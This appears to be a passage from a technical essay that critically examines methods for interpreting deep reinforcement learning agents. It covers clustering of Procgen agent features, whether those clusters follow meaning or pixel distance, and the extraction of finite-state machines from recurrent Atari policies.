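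The equivalence holds for a single step, with the map positions treated as fixed. In ordinary k-means, the points stay fixed while the centres converge, but every update to this agent also changes $f$ and $g$, which moves the points. The usual proof that k-means converges therefore doesn't cover this case, though the small steps help by preventing any single batch from moving a centre far.

The same loss also falls if a map position moves toward its centre. Any gradient that reaches $g$ or the feature layers therefore pulls a cluster's states together, adding to the tightening from the map loss.

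### What the stability tests can show

Zhang and colleagues found that the trained map kept its well-separated clusters when they halved the roughly 25,000 CoinRun states and when they changed the seed. Both changes had altered the t-SNE maps.

The halving test was almost certain to give this result. After training, $g$ is a fixed formula that computes each state's position from that state's feature alone, so removing 12,500 states doesn't move the remaining dots, whatever the agent has learned. A trained network that arranged the states in a meaningless way would also pass. The seed test has the same weakness if the new seed only changes how the map is drawn or which states are sampled, because the trained formula has no random start.

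This stability is still useful in practice because a researcher can play new episodes and follow the agent across the same map, which t-SNE doesn't allow. Zhang and colleagues provide an interactive viewer for exploring the clusters and a program that makes video clips of each one. The method groups the states automatically, but a person still has to watch the clips and write down what the states in each cluster have in common.

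It is harder to tell whether a new agent, trained from scratch with another seed, would form the same clusters. The cluster numbers can't be compared directly, because cluster 3 in one agent could correspond to cluster 6 in the other. One could instead show both agents the same frames and count the pairs of frames that both agents group together or both separate.

That count needs a correction for chance. Two random divisions into eight equal clusters put a given pair together in both with probability $1/64$ and separate it in both with probability $49/64$, so they agree on 78 per cent of pairs. A raw agreement of 80 per cent would therefore be only slightly better than chance.

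Zhang and colleagues released trained agents for Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper, but with only one seed for each game. Comparing clusters across seeds therefore requires training more agents, for 25 million time steps each under the published settings. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a cluster such as "making small jumps" regularly results from learning Ninja or is peculiar to one trained network.

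### Scoring the clusters

Zhang and colleagues also use cluster-quality scores to compare ways of reducing the features. Scores of this kind reward clusters that are compact and far apart. A common one is the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and $b$ the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is

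$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and about 0 when the labels have nothing to do with position.

The module gives each state the label of the nearest centre on the trained plane, so states with the same label lie close together there almost by definition. Another map of the same features might preserve the original neighbours equally well but score lower because it places some of the dividing lines differently.

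This advantage can be large even when the data contains no clusters. For example, points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 can be split into two halves at the middle. A point at 0.25 is then on average 0.125 from the points in its own half and 0.5 from those in the other, so it scores 0.75. The average over the whole line is about 0.63. If the labels were drawn in a t-SNE map instead, the same scores would tend to favour t-SNE.

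The comparison would be fairer with labels that don't come from any of the maps, such as the game's own record of whether the player is in the air. *LambdaLens* mentions measures that check whether a map creates or destroys the structure of such classes, while allowing one class to occupy several clusters. This is useful here because a short hop and a high jump may reasonably form separate clusters, even though the player is in the air in both.

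Scoring the module's own labels in the full feature space would also help. If the clusters were compact there too, the plane could not have created them by squeezing unrelated states together. The losses might still have tightened the clusters, unless the features came from an agent trained without those losses.

### How many clusters?

The researcher has to choose the number of centres before training. With a recorded agent, one can rerun k-means with a different number in a few minutes. In this study, the policy receives the cluster index, so changing the codebook means training a new agent.

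Zhang and colleagues trained Jumper agents with 4, 8 and 12 centres and found that the number made little difference to the game score. This is reassuring for users of the method, but it doesn't help them choose the number. An agent could play equally well with 4 clusters that each mix several situations, or with 12 that split one situation into pieces. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a comparison with unclustered reference data, which is a more direct way to choose the number.

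Eight clusters may be too few for Ninja. In the descriptions that Zhang and colleagues publish with their code, one cluster needs two separate interpretations. In some of its states, the agent walks in from the far left of the scene. In others, there is no higher ledge to jump to, and the agent crosses the first platform and prepares to jump to the next one. Zhang and colleagues also use their interactive viewer to find smaller groups inside the clusters. Both findings make it risky to read each cluster as one skill, but they aren't faults in the agent, since the researchers chose the number of clusters.

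### Does the module affect play?

The agents with the module scored about the same as plain PPO agents. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds on an unlimited supply of levels in the games' easy mode, so an agent would have gained little by memorising particular levels. The similar scores remove the objection that an agent might become easier to interpret only by playing worse.

The finding that 4, 8 and 12 centres gave similar scores doesn't show that the agent uses the clusters. Since the cluster number adds no information to the feature, a policy could play equally well whether it ignored the number or relied on it heavily, and either would fit the finding.

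Equal scores also don't imply that the two kinds of agent have similar features. Most directions in the feature space have no effect on a plain PPO agent's outputs, so the added losses can rearrange the features a lot without making the agent play worse. Testing whether plain PPO forms these clusters by itself would require training the map and the centres on the features of a plain agent after it has finished training.

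## Are the clusters ordered by meaning or by pixel distance?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the clusters in their Procgen agents go "beyond pixel distances" and reflect what a situation means in the game. Procgen's changing scenery makes this possible to test, but pixel distance is a weak baseline. It combines the differences over all 12,288 numbers in a frame, so whatever covers most of the screen dominates it. Brightening the background by 20 units, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, changes the frame slightly more than erasing an 8-by-8-pixel player who differs from the background by 150 units. The distances are about 2,200 and 2,100.

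Showing that the clusters don't follow pixel distance is not enough to show that they follow meaning, because they could follow a local visual cue such as the position of a wall or a ledge. For example, a network that responded only to a wall at the edge of the screen would also depart from pixel distance, without understanding Ninja.

### What the clusters contain

Zhang and colleagues watched clips from each of the eight Ninja clusters and described what the agent was doing. They also looked at each cluster's mean image, which is the average of all its frames, pixel by pixel. Five of the clusters are especially informative:

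| Cluster | What the agent does | What the mean image shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to a higher one | The current ledge, with higher ledges ahead |
| 5 | Walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to one at the same height or lower | The current ledge, with level or lower ledges ahead |
| 6 | Makes a high jump with the ledge below still in view | The jumping agent and the ledge below |
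| 4 | Makes a high jump and loses sight of the ledge below | The jumping agent |
| 7 | Moves to the right edge of the scene and touches the mushroom | The wall and platform at the far right |

Clusters 3 and 5 are the best evidence that the clusters are ordered by meaning. The agent is walking along a ledge in both, but they differ in the jump it is about to make. Clusters 4 and 6 suggest pixel distance instead. Both show the agent making a high jump, and the label changes when the ledge drops off the bottom of the screen. Whether the ledge is visible could matter for steering the landing, but this looks more like a division by what is on screen.

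In FruitBot, the clusters depend on where the robot is on the screen and relative to the walls and gaps. In one cluster it approaches a wall on the left of the screen, in another on the right, and in another in the middle. In others, the wall is still some way off. These distinctions are useful for steering through the next gap, but none of the eight descriptions mentions fruit or the harmful objects that subtract points, although these determine much of the score. If the agent distinguishes fruit ahead from a harmful object ahead, these clusters don't capture the difference.

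The Jumper clusters mostly follow the compass. One contains states in which the carrot is just below the agent, another contains states in which it is just to the right, and so on. A rule using only the compass needle and the distance bar could probably reproduce much of this grouping. The local cue and the meaning are hard to separate here, even in principle, because the needle exists to show where the goal is.

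The descriptions are tidy partly because Zhang and colleagues chose eight clusters so that each would have, as far as possible, a single interpretation. With four clusters in Jumper, one contained the agent touching carrots to its upper left, its right and its lower right, which call for quite different movements. With twelve, the clusters were too fragmented to describe coherently. This is a sensible way to make a tool readable, but it makes eight describable clusters weaker evidence than they would be if the number had been chosen for another reason.

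### Why a sharp mean image is ambiguous

Suppose we average two frames from a cluster pixel by pixel. The mean is 40 where both frames show a wall with a brightness of 40, so the wall stays visible. The mean is 115 where one frame shows sky at 200 and the other shows a cave at 30, which produces a grey that appears in neither. Over thousands of frames, the backgrounds blur, and only structures that occupy the same place in most frames keep their outlines.

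A visible outline shows that the frames have something in common, since random labels would make all eight mean images look nearly the same. But the outline comes from similar pixels in similar places, which clustering by pixel distance would also produce. K-means on the raw pixels would tend to give sharper mean images, because it minimizes the squared distances between frames and their cluster's mean.

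The FruitBot mean images are blurred because the backgrounds vary so much. This fits the claim that the clusters are ordered by meaning somewhat better than a sharp outline does, but a cluster whose frames had nothing in common would also produce a blurred image. Mean images help in naming a cluster, but they don't show whether the network formed it by appearance or by meaning.

Frames that share a cluster despite different scenery are more relevant to this question. Zhang and colleagues show a small group of frames in the Ninja map where the agent stands at the edge of a ledge in several quite different scenes. But like the Space Invaders screenshots from the early work on DQN, these are chosen examples, with no count of how often such cases occur.

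### Trained and untrained networks

The main numerical evidence comes from comparing trained networks with raw ones, whose weights are still random. Zhang and colleagues collected 50,000 states, measured each state's pixel distance from the mean image of its cluster, and averaged the results over the eight clusters. They also calculated the cluster transition probability $p$, the share of steps at which the agent passes from one cluster to another. The agent stays in a cluster for about $1/p$ steps on average, or about 10 steps if it changes clusters 100 times in 1,000 steps.

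| Game and network | Mean pixel distance (standard deviation) | Transition probability | Mean run, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot, trained | 100.00 (71.33) | 0.1081 | 9.3 |
| FruitBot, untrained | 77.10 (49.94) | 0.2834 | 3.5 |
| Jumper, trained | 110.29 (62.29) | 0.2224 | 4.5 |
| Jumper, untrained | 104.57 (58.31) | 0.5829 | 1.7 |
| Ninja, trained | 141.50 (67.88) | 0.2680 | 3.7 |
| Ninja, untrained | 87.61 (62.43) | 0.2712 | 3.7 |

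Pixel distance within clusters is higher for the trained network in all three games, by 30 per cent in FruitBot, 5 per cent in Jumper and 62 per cent in Ninja. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained clusters group states that look different but mean similar things. The pixel distances alone aren't enough to establish this, because random labels would also give a distance close to the maximum, for the same reason that the random Atari clusterings had high inertia.

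Random labels spread evenly over eight clusters would have a transition probability of 0.875, and the trained networks are far below that. FruitBot gives the clearest result, since its clusters became more varied in appearance while the runs of consecutive steps in the same cluster became 2.6 times as long. In Jumper, the runs lengthened by the same factor, but pixel distance hardly changed. In Ninja, which supplies most of the published examples, pixel distance rose the most and the runs stayed the same length.

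Several other differences between the networks could have produced these numbers. It is unclear from the description of the method whether both networks processed the same frames. If the untrained network played its own games, it would have acted roughly at random. A random player in Ninja seldom gets far from the first platform, so its frames would look alike however they were clustered. Dividing each figure by the average distance of all the frames from their overall mean image would largely correct for this.

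The untrained network's map and cluster centres were also untrained, so the comparison combines the effect of learning to play with the effect of fitting the clusters to the data. A fairer baseline would keep the random network but train the map and centres on its features.

Untrained centres could also divide the states very unevenly, which matters because the pixel figure is an average over clusters, not over states. Suppose two clusters held 24,000 states each, at an average distance of 140, and the other six shared 2,000 states at an average distance of 70. The average over clusters would be 87.5, almost the figure for untrained Ninja. The average over states would be 137, close to the figure for trained Ninja, so the six small clusters could in principle account for the whole gap between trained and untrained Ninja.

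Uneven clusters would also distort the transition probability. If one cluster held 85 per cent of the states and the other seven shared the rest equally, even random labels would change at only 27 per cent of steps, which is again the figure for untrained Ninja. These sizes are hypothetical, and the real clusters may be much more even, but readers can't interpret the table with confidence without the real sizes.

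The standard deviations are large compared with the differences, especially in Jumper, where the averages are less than 6 apart and single states vary by about 60, so the two sets of distances overlap almost completely. The averages themselves are still fairly precise because they are taken over 50,000 states. The networks are a greater source of uncertainty, because the table appears to use only one trained and one untrained network per game. A different random start might be enough to reverse the small gap in Jumper.

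### Cutting the module off from the agent

The clustering module can tighten the features it clusters, so Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent that the module couldn't influence. They blocked the gradient of the map loss before it reached the feature layers and stopped feeding the cluster number back to the policy. The result is an ordinary PPO agent with a map attached, which provides very nearly the test needed to tell whether the clusters are ordered by meaning or by pixel distance.

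Zhang and colleagues report that states in the same cluster still had similar interpretations. The agent scored about as well as before, but the boundaries between clusters became less distinct, and states near them were harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that semantic clustering is "an intrinsic property of DRL" (deep reinforcement learning) and that their module only sharpens it.

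This is the study's best evidence that the groups don't come from the module. It also confirms that the module changes the features, as expected from the form of the map loss. In the normal agent, a stop-gradient already prevents the centres from pulling states directly toward themselves. The extra sharpness must therefore come from the map loss or from feeding the cluster number to the policy, and the test removed both at once.

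The test doesn't fully support the word "intrinsic". Zhang and colleagues base the claim on two maps, which they compare with their earlier maps of CoinRun, and on their own reading of the clusters. They report no pixel distances, run lengths or ratings for this agent. They also didn't attach the same passive map to an untrained network. Random convolutional layers preserve much of an image's layout, so some describable clusters, such as "the wall is on the left", might appear there too.

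### What the raters could judge

Fifteen paid raters watched clips sorted by cluster. Each rated two games, so every game had ten raters. After each cluster, they rated two statements about the clips from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end of each game, they rated a statement about how useful the clusters were. The table gives the mean scores.

| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
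|---|---|---|---|
| The clips of a cluster consistently show the same skill | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| The clips match the description of the skill | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the AI's decisions | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.20 |

The standard errors range from 0.11 to 0.22, so the raters generally agreed with the statements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FruitBot scored slightly lower because "near the wall" and "left of centre" are matters of judgement, whereas raters can refer to a compass in Jumper and ledges in Ninja.

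The score of 4.2 is hard to interpret because there was no comparison set. Clips from pixel clusters might have scored 4.0. A group of frames with the right-hand wall in view would mostly show the agent finishing a level, and raters could reasonably call that a consistent skill. People also tend to agree with statements put to them, and these raters were given a description to check the clips against.

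The ratings would be much more informative if raters watched an unlabelled clip and chose which of the eight descriptions fits it, with a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly. Other raters could do the same for pixel clusters, using descriptions written with equal care. The difference between the two success rates would measure what the agent's features add beyond pixel similarity.

### Measuring feature distance directly

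Clusters give a coarse view of a feature space, but the distances between states can also be compared directly. Cross, Cockburn and colleagues did this in a brain-imaging study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (2021). Six people played Pong, Space Invaders and Enduro in a scanner, and the researchers fed the frames from their games to trained DQN networks. For each layer, they ranked pairs of frames by distance and correlated this ranking with the ranking by pixel distance. They left out pairs recorded on the same day so that frames from the same stretch of play couldn't inflate the correlation.

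In Pong, they also labelled each frame with the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity. Distances in the first layer had a correlation of 0.9 with pixel distance. Distances in the third and fourth layers had correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 with the distances between labels, while pixel distance had a correlation of only 0.058 with label distance. That correlation is so low partly because the ball is tiny, so if its positions in two frames don't overlap, the pixel distance is about the same whether they are 5 pixels apart or 50. Distances in the later layers did reflect how far apart the ball's positions were.

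In Space Invaders, the correlation with pixel distance fell from 0.91 in the first layer to −0.16 in the last. This is stronger evidence against ordering by pixel distance than anything in the Procgen study, and it comes from a game with fixed scenes. But there were no labels for Space Invaders, so we don't know what replaced the pixel ordering in the last layer.

Enduro, a driving game, should have been the best test because its colours change completely with the weather and the time of day, while the driving stays much the same. The players' choices between left and right had no measurable connection with either. Yet all four layers of the network gave very similar distances, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that most of the filters they examined across Enduro and Space Invaders still carried information about irrelevant features. Their diagram shows day and night frames lying together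 whenever the car ahead is on the same side, but it is an illustration of what a useful representation would do, not a measurement.

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) examined how the features relate to the policy, which none of the above shows. They trained two networks, identical except for the output layers, on a maze with six successive two-way choices, seen from above. They trained one with DQN and the other with PPO. They then compared the features of every pair of positions before and after training, looking separately at pairs with the same best action and at pairs that are equivalent in the structure of the maze. Two positions are equivalent if they become the same problem once the actions are renamed. In a 2-by-2 grid with the goal in one corner, for example, the two squares next to the goal are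 equivalent, even though the agent has to go up from one and right from the other.

PPO made features more similar for positions with the same best action, but not much more similar for structurally equivalent positions. DQN did roughly the reverse. Overlap between the two kinds of pair can't explain the PPO result, because only 5 per cent of pairs with the same best action were also structurally equivalent. Halvagal and colleagues also trained a third agent that predicts values, like DQN, but learns only from its current play, like PPO. Its features resembled DQN's, so the difference seems to come from what the network learns to predict rather than how the agent collects data.

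This supports Zhang and colleagues in one important respect, since they also used PPO with a shared network. The grouping by action appeared during training, so it can't simply reflect how similar the pictures were before training. The result also counts against the idea that the value estimate dominates the features of a shared PPO network, because even the layers specific to the value estimate grouped positions by action in this maze. Procgen may be different, because there the separate critic's features were much more strongly linked over time than the actor's.

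The effect was less widespread in Pong, where only the last layers of PPO's network produced more similar features for frames with the same action. It was strongest in the part that computes the action. Zhang and colleagues take their features from just before the output layers, where such grouping is most likely but also least surprising, because the network has to separate the actions by then.

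### Do the features ignore scenery?

Procgen agents can memorise scenery when it helps them predict reward. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes two Ninja levels whose opening frames show the same situation against different backgrounds. A trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and $\gamma = 0.999$, the opening frames have values of about 9.76 and 9.51. Only the background identifies the level. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted a higher value for the shorter one, so its features must have kept some detail that distinguishes the two.

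The same agent's predicted value rose almost in a straight line over the course of a level, as if it had learned how many steps remained. A PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern. The spread in predicted values across opening frames generally shrank as the number of training levels grew. With enough levels, the network can no longer infer a level's length from its scenery, so memorising the scenery stops being useful.

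Zhang and colleagues trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so their agents should be more like the 10,000-level agent. This makes their conclusion more plausible for their own agents, but it may not hold for agents trained on 200 levels, a common setup in research on generalisation. If memorised scenery affects the clusters, a 200-level agent's clusters should follow the backgrounds more closely, but nobody seems to have compared the clusters of the two kinds of agent.

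Raileanu and Fergus also took 1,000 frames from 20 training levels, gave each one ten different backgrounds, and measured how far the features moved in Ninja, Jumper and Climber, another Procgen game. The features of ordinary PPO trained on 200 levels moved further than those of their own agents, which used separate networks for policy and value. In some cases, the features of PPO trained on 10,000 levels moved less than either. Changing the background leaves the state of the game untouched, so any movement of the features must be due to appearance. But the test doesn't compare these shifts with the distances between frames that need different actions, so we can't tell whether the shifts are small enough to be harmless.

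Features can also track the right quantity through the wrong cue. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work showed that agents rely on this cue. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues built on that work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), testing agents on modified Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. Every type of agent tested lost performance across the modified games as a whole, while people adapted far better. The changes can be as small as moving the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one to three pixels.

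A cluster of Pong frames labelled "the ball is coming in low" could therefore be consistent in ordinary play and still depend on the opponent's paddle. Watching clips would never reveal this, because the ball's path and the paddle's position always go together in the recording. Removing irrelevant scenery from the input helps with part of the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that agents given object masks without the background still performed well when the objects' appearance changed, but remained vulnerable to changes in the game's rules.

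### A test that could decide the question

The existing studies each contain part of a decisive test. Cross and colleagues compared features with pixels, Halvagal and colleagues compared them with actions before and after training, and Raileanu and Fergus changed the background while keeping the situation fixed. One experiment on Procgen could combine these:

1. Train an ordinary PPO agent, with any clustering module cut off from it, and record frames from many levels. Use only pairs of frames from different levels, so that closeness in time can't make them similar.
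2. For each pair, measure the distance between the full 256-number features, the pixel distance, and the distance under the policy similarity metric, which compares what the agent does now and later.
3. Repeat the feature measurements on the same frames with several untrained networks.
4. Make eight clusters from the trained features, eight from the untrained features and eight from the pixels, all with the same algorithm, and compare how far the agent's behaviour varies within them.

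The policy distance needs two adjustments. First, the comparison should start at the next action, because the features determine the current action probabilities and so guarantee some agreement about the current action. Starting later would remove most of this circularity. Second, Procgen actions that have the same effect should be treated as the same action. Ninja has two that move the player to the right, as Raileanu and Fergus point out, and counting them as different would make similar behaviour look dissimilar.

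Pixel distance and policy distance will themselves be correlated to some extent, and the analysis has to allow for that. Let $r_{fb}$ be the correlation between feature distance and behaviour (policy distance), $r_{fx}$ that between feature distance and pixel distance, and $r_{xb}$ that between pixel distance and behaviour. The partial correlation,

$$\frac{r_{fb} - r_{fx}\,r_{xb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fx}^2)(1-r_{xb}^2)}},$$

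estimates how closely features follow behaviour once pixel distance has been taken into account. If $r_{fx} = 0.75$ and $r_{xb} = 0.4$, then a correlation of 0.30 between features and behaviour gives a partial correlation of zero, because pixel distance accounts for all of it. A correlation of 0.50 would leave 0.33.

It would also help to fix the categories before looking at any clusters. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, did this for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They sorted frames into eight classes, according to whether the target lay to the left or right of the block, above or below it, and clockwise or anticlockwise from it. The network learned by imitating a person, not from rewards, but its image features still gathered into these classes during training. For two classes with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$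 and mean features $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, Qi and colleagues measured the separation by

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}.$$

With both variances equal to 1, the score is 1 if the means are 1 apart and 0.01 if they are 10 apart, so a lower score means better separation. In Ninja, the classes could be "next ledge higher" and "next ledge level or lower", taken from the game's record of the level. Researchers would no longer have to describe the clusters first and then judge whether the descriptions fit.

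Ruling out local cues as well requires frames in which appearance and meaning conflict. For each original frame, one could make a twin that shows the same situation against a new background, and a lookalike in which a small change calls for a different action, such as a ledge moved from above the player to below. The twin would be farther from the original in pixel distance than the lookalike. One would count how often the trained features place the original nearer to the twin than to the lookalike. This would happen nearly every time if the features followed meaning, and almost never if they followed pixel distance. Running the same test on the untrained networks would show how much of the result comes from the convolutional layers alone.

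## What changes when the internal state carries the agent's history?

The Procgen agents compute their features from the current frame alone. A recurrent network also has a memory vector $h_t$, which it carries from one step to the next. At each step it combines this vector with the features $f_t$ of the new observation,

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t),$$

and it chooses its next action from the result. The memory vector can therefore depend on everything the agent has observed since the episode began.

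Plain k-means can find different clusters when the internal state carries the agent's history. In the maze where the agent walks to a ball and back, k-means on the coordinates mixed up the two journeys. A recurrent agent that receives only coordinates must record whether it has reached the ball, so its memory vectors differ between the journeys. K-means still ignores the order of the vectors, but each vector already reflects the order of the observations, so shuffling the observations before the network receives them would change the vectors.

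When a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes a token (a word or part of one), its layers draw on the activations at all earlier positions in the text rather than on a single vector that it keeps updating. *Understanding Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (2024) relies on this to represent each step of a written argument. It averages the activations over the question and all the steps so far, then clusters the averages.

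A vector can contain the history even if the history has little effect on the distances between vectors. To judge the clusters, we need a definition of when two memory states count as the same.

### When are two memory states equivalent?

Automata theory, which studies simple abstract machines, has an exact criterion. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each labelled with an action, and every input moves it from its current state to a definite next one. Two states are equivalent if every possible sequence of future inputs draws the same actions from both. If $\pi(h)$ is the action in state $h$, and $\delta^*(h, w)$ is the state that the machine reaches from $h$ after the input sequence $w$, this means

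$$\pi(\delta^*(h, w)) = \pi(\delta^*(h', w)) \quad \text{for every finite } w,$$

including the empty sequence, which covers the current action.

Suppose a machine can wait or jump, and receives a 1 when a signal appears and a 0 otherwise:

| State | Action | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | B | C |
| B | wait | A | C |
| C | jump | A | C |

To find the equivalent states, we start by grouping states with the same action, which gives {A, B} and {C}. We then split any group whose members move to different groups after the same input. After a 0, A and B swap places, so both stay in their group. After a 1, both move to C. Neither group needs splitting, so A and B merge into a single waiting state. The machine tracked whether the number of zeros since the last signal was odd or even, but this never affected its actions.

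If B instead stayed at B after a 1, that input would make the agent jump if it was in A and wait if it was in B. The two states would then have to remain separate, even though their current actions are the same.

Equivalent states can be far apart in the feature space, and states with different actions can be close together. Suppose the memory vectors are (10, 0) for A, (−10, 0) for B and (10, 1) for C. A is 20 away from B, its equivalent, but only 1 away from C, which has a different action. K-means with two clusters would put A with C and leave B on its own. A tiny difference between two vectors can also change what the agent does a hundred steps later.

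The criterion resembles bisimulation, but it leaves out the environment and counts every input sequence, even those the game could never produce. It is also all or nothing, so it applies only once the memory has a finite number of states.

### Extracting a machine from a network

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found a way to make the memory finite. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector into a short code and then rebuilds the vector from the code. Each unit of the code could only be −1, 0 or 1. The usual squashing function, $\tanh$, is steep around zero, so few units would settle there. They replaced it with

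$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

whose slope at zero is $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$, so a range of inputs gives values near zero. Rounding to the nearest level has no useful gradient, so during training they passed the gradient through as if the rounding were absent.

They trained one autoencoder on the memory vectors and another on the observation features, then inserted both into the agent's network, so all information about the past had to pass through the code. To compensate for the autoencoders' imperfect reconstructions, they could also fine-tune the altered network to match the original's action probabilities.

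A 64-unit code has $3^{64}$ possible values, about $3 \times 10^{30}$, but an agent visits very few of them. Koul and colleagues ran the altered network and treated each distinct memory code as a state. They listed the transitions in a table with a row for each state and a column for each observation code. A standard algorithm then merged states into the smallest equivalent machine.

The first tests used small tasks for which the correct machine was known. One task needed no memory, one needed only an internal counter, and one needed both memory and observations. The networks learned by imitating a perfect policy. The method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 settings.

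The Atari agents learned with A3C, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that, like PPO, trains action probabilities and a value estimate together. Their memory vectors each had 32 numbers. The table gives the range over four combinations of code sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observation codes after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
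| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Replacing the network with the machine is a stricter test than describing clusters, because a machine that left out something important would usually play worse. In four games the machine played as well as the network or nearly so. In Breakout its score fell by almost half, which Koul and colleagues traced to one situation. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never did. The autoencoders had reproduced this situation badly because it is so rare, and a clustering that fits the average state well could fail in the same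 way.

Much of the performance in the harder games also came from fine-tuning. Directly after the insertion, the Breakout network scored between 25 and 85. The final machine is therefore partly a new policy that imitates the old one, and some of its states may not correspond to distinctions in the original memory.

The machines seemed to show what each agent used its memory for. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine has only one observation code, so it plays a fixed sequence of actions whatever is on the screen. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same next state regardless of the current state, and Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent needed no memory.

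### Decision points that don't matter

Two members of this team were later more critical of the small machines. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) found that single states of the merged machines contained frames from situations a person would call unrelated. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state received frames from early in the game, when many pellets were left, and from near the end, when few were. It also received frames with a ghost close by and frames with no threat. Merging equivalent states preserves the agent's actions, but the states merged may not mean the same thing to a human.

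Danesh and colleagues therefore returned to the unmerged machine and simplified only its diagram. They replaced each chain of single-successor states with one arrow and combined parallel arrows between the same two states. This left the decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation.

One Pong agent reached a decision point once per round, and three loops led out of it. The frames that sent the agent into different loops were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. This looks like a practical example of the machine that counted zeros, although here the routines could differ.

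To find out whether such decisions mattered, the researchers removed the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most used branch instead. If the score held up, the removal became permanent. These are the results for the larger of two code sizes:

| Task | Decision points | After pruning | Score | Score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
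| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

All seven Atari machines, including those for Bowling, Boxing and Breakout, ended with no decision points, so they could play a fixed list of actions without any input from the screen and score just as well. Stronger agents gave the same result. For example, a Seaquest agent trained with R2D2, a later method, scored about 390,000, and its machine kept the same score with no decision points left.

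This is possible because the researchers used versions of the games with no randomness, where a sequence of buttons that works once always works. Danesh and colleagues point out that the agents could have simply learned such a sequence, but most hadn't. They reacted to the screen in ways that made no difference to the score. A cluster of Atari states can therefore be consistent, and even affect the next action, without marking a distinction that matters to the score.

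The control tasks, which do involve chance, gave different results. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the two decisions left after pruning depend mainly on how fast the pole is falling and in which direction. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 19 of 249 decision points. Danesh and colleagues also tried Atari games with added randomness and got large machines whose states hardly overlapped between episodes. Either the extraction failed, or the agents had stored many fixed routines and picked the closest one.

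The missing randomness also weakens the earlier conclusion about Pong. One of Koul and colleagues' tables has 380 rows and 374 columns, or 142,120 cells. In the similar Pong machine of Danesh and colleagues, only 2 of 384 states had more than one successor, so all but a few hundred of those cells were probably empty. Koul and colleagues cite a merging algorithm designed for tables with gaps, where an empty cell can't prevent a merger. If nearly every observation code occurs in only one state, no two states can be shown to respond differently to the same observation, and all the states with the same action can merge. The result would be one state per action and no apparent need for memory, whether or not the network used it. When each frame appears at only one moment, the recording fits a policy that uses only the current frame as well as it fits one that ignores the frames and uses only the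 time.

Researchers still extract finite-state machines from recurrent agents. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so to connect learned policies with formal verification. One of its two methods applies Alergia, which clusters points in the recorded histories by merging those with statistically similar futures. It uses only observations and actions, not the agent's memory vectors.

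### Comparing the motion instead of the positions

A finite machine records which state follows which but discards how the memory vector moves in between. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed a method that compares this motion between two networks, called dynamical similarity analysis. It has three steps:

1. Record the memory vectors and join each one to several of its predecessors, so that every point describes a short stretch of history.
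2. Find the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next point from the current one, $x_{t+1} \approx A x_t$. A network's own update rule is not linear, but with enough history in each point a linear rule can be a good approximation.
3. Compare the matrices of the two networks after rotating or reflecting one feature space to match the other as well as possible:

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_C \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert$$

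Here $C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

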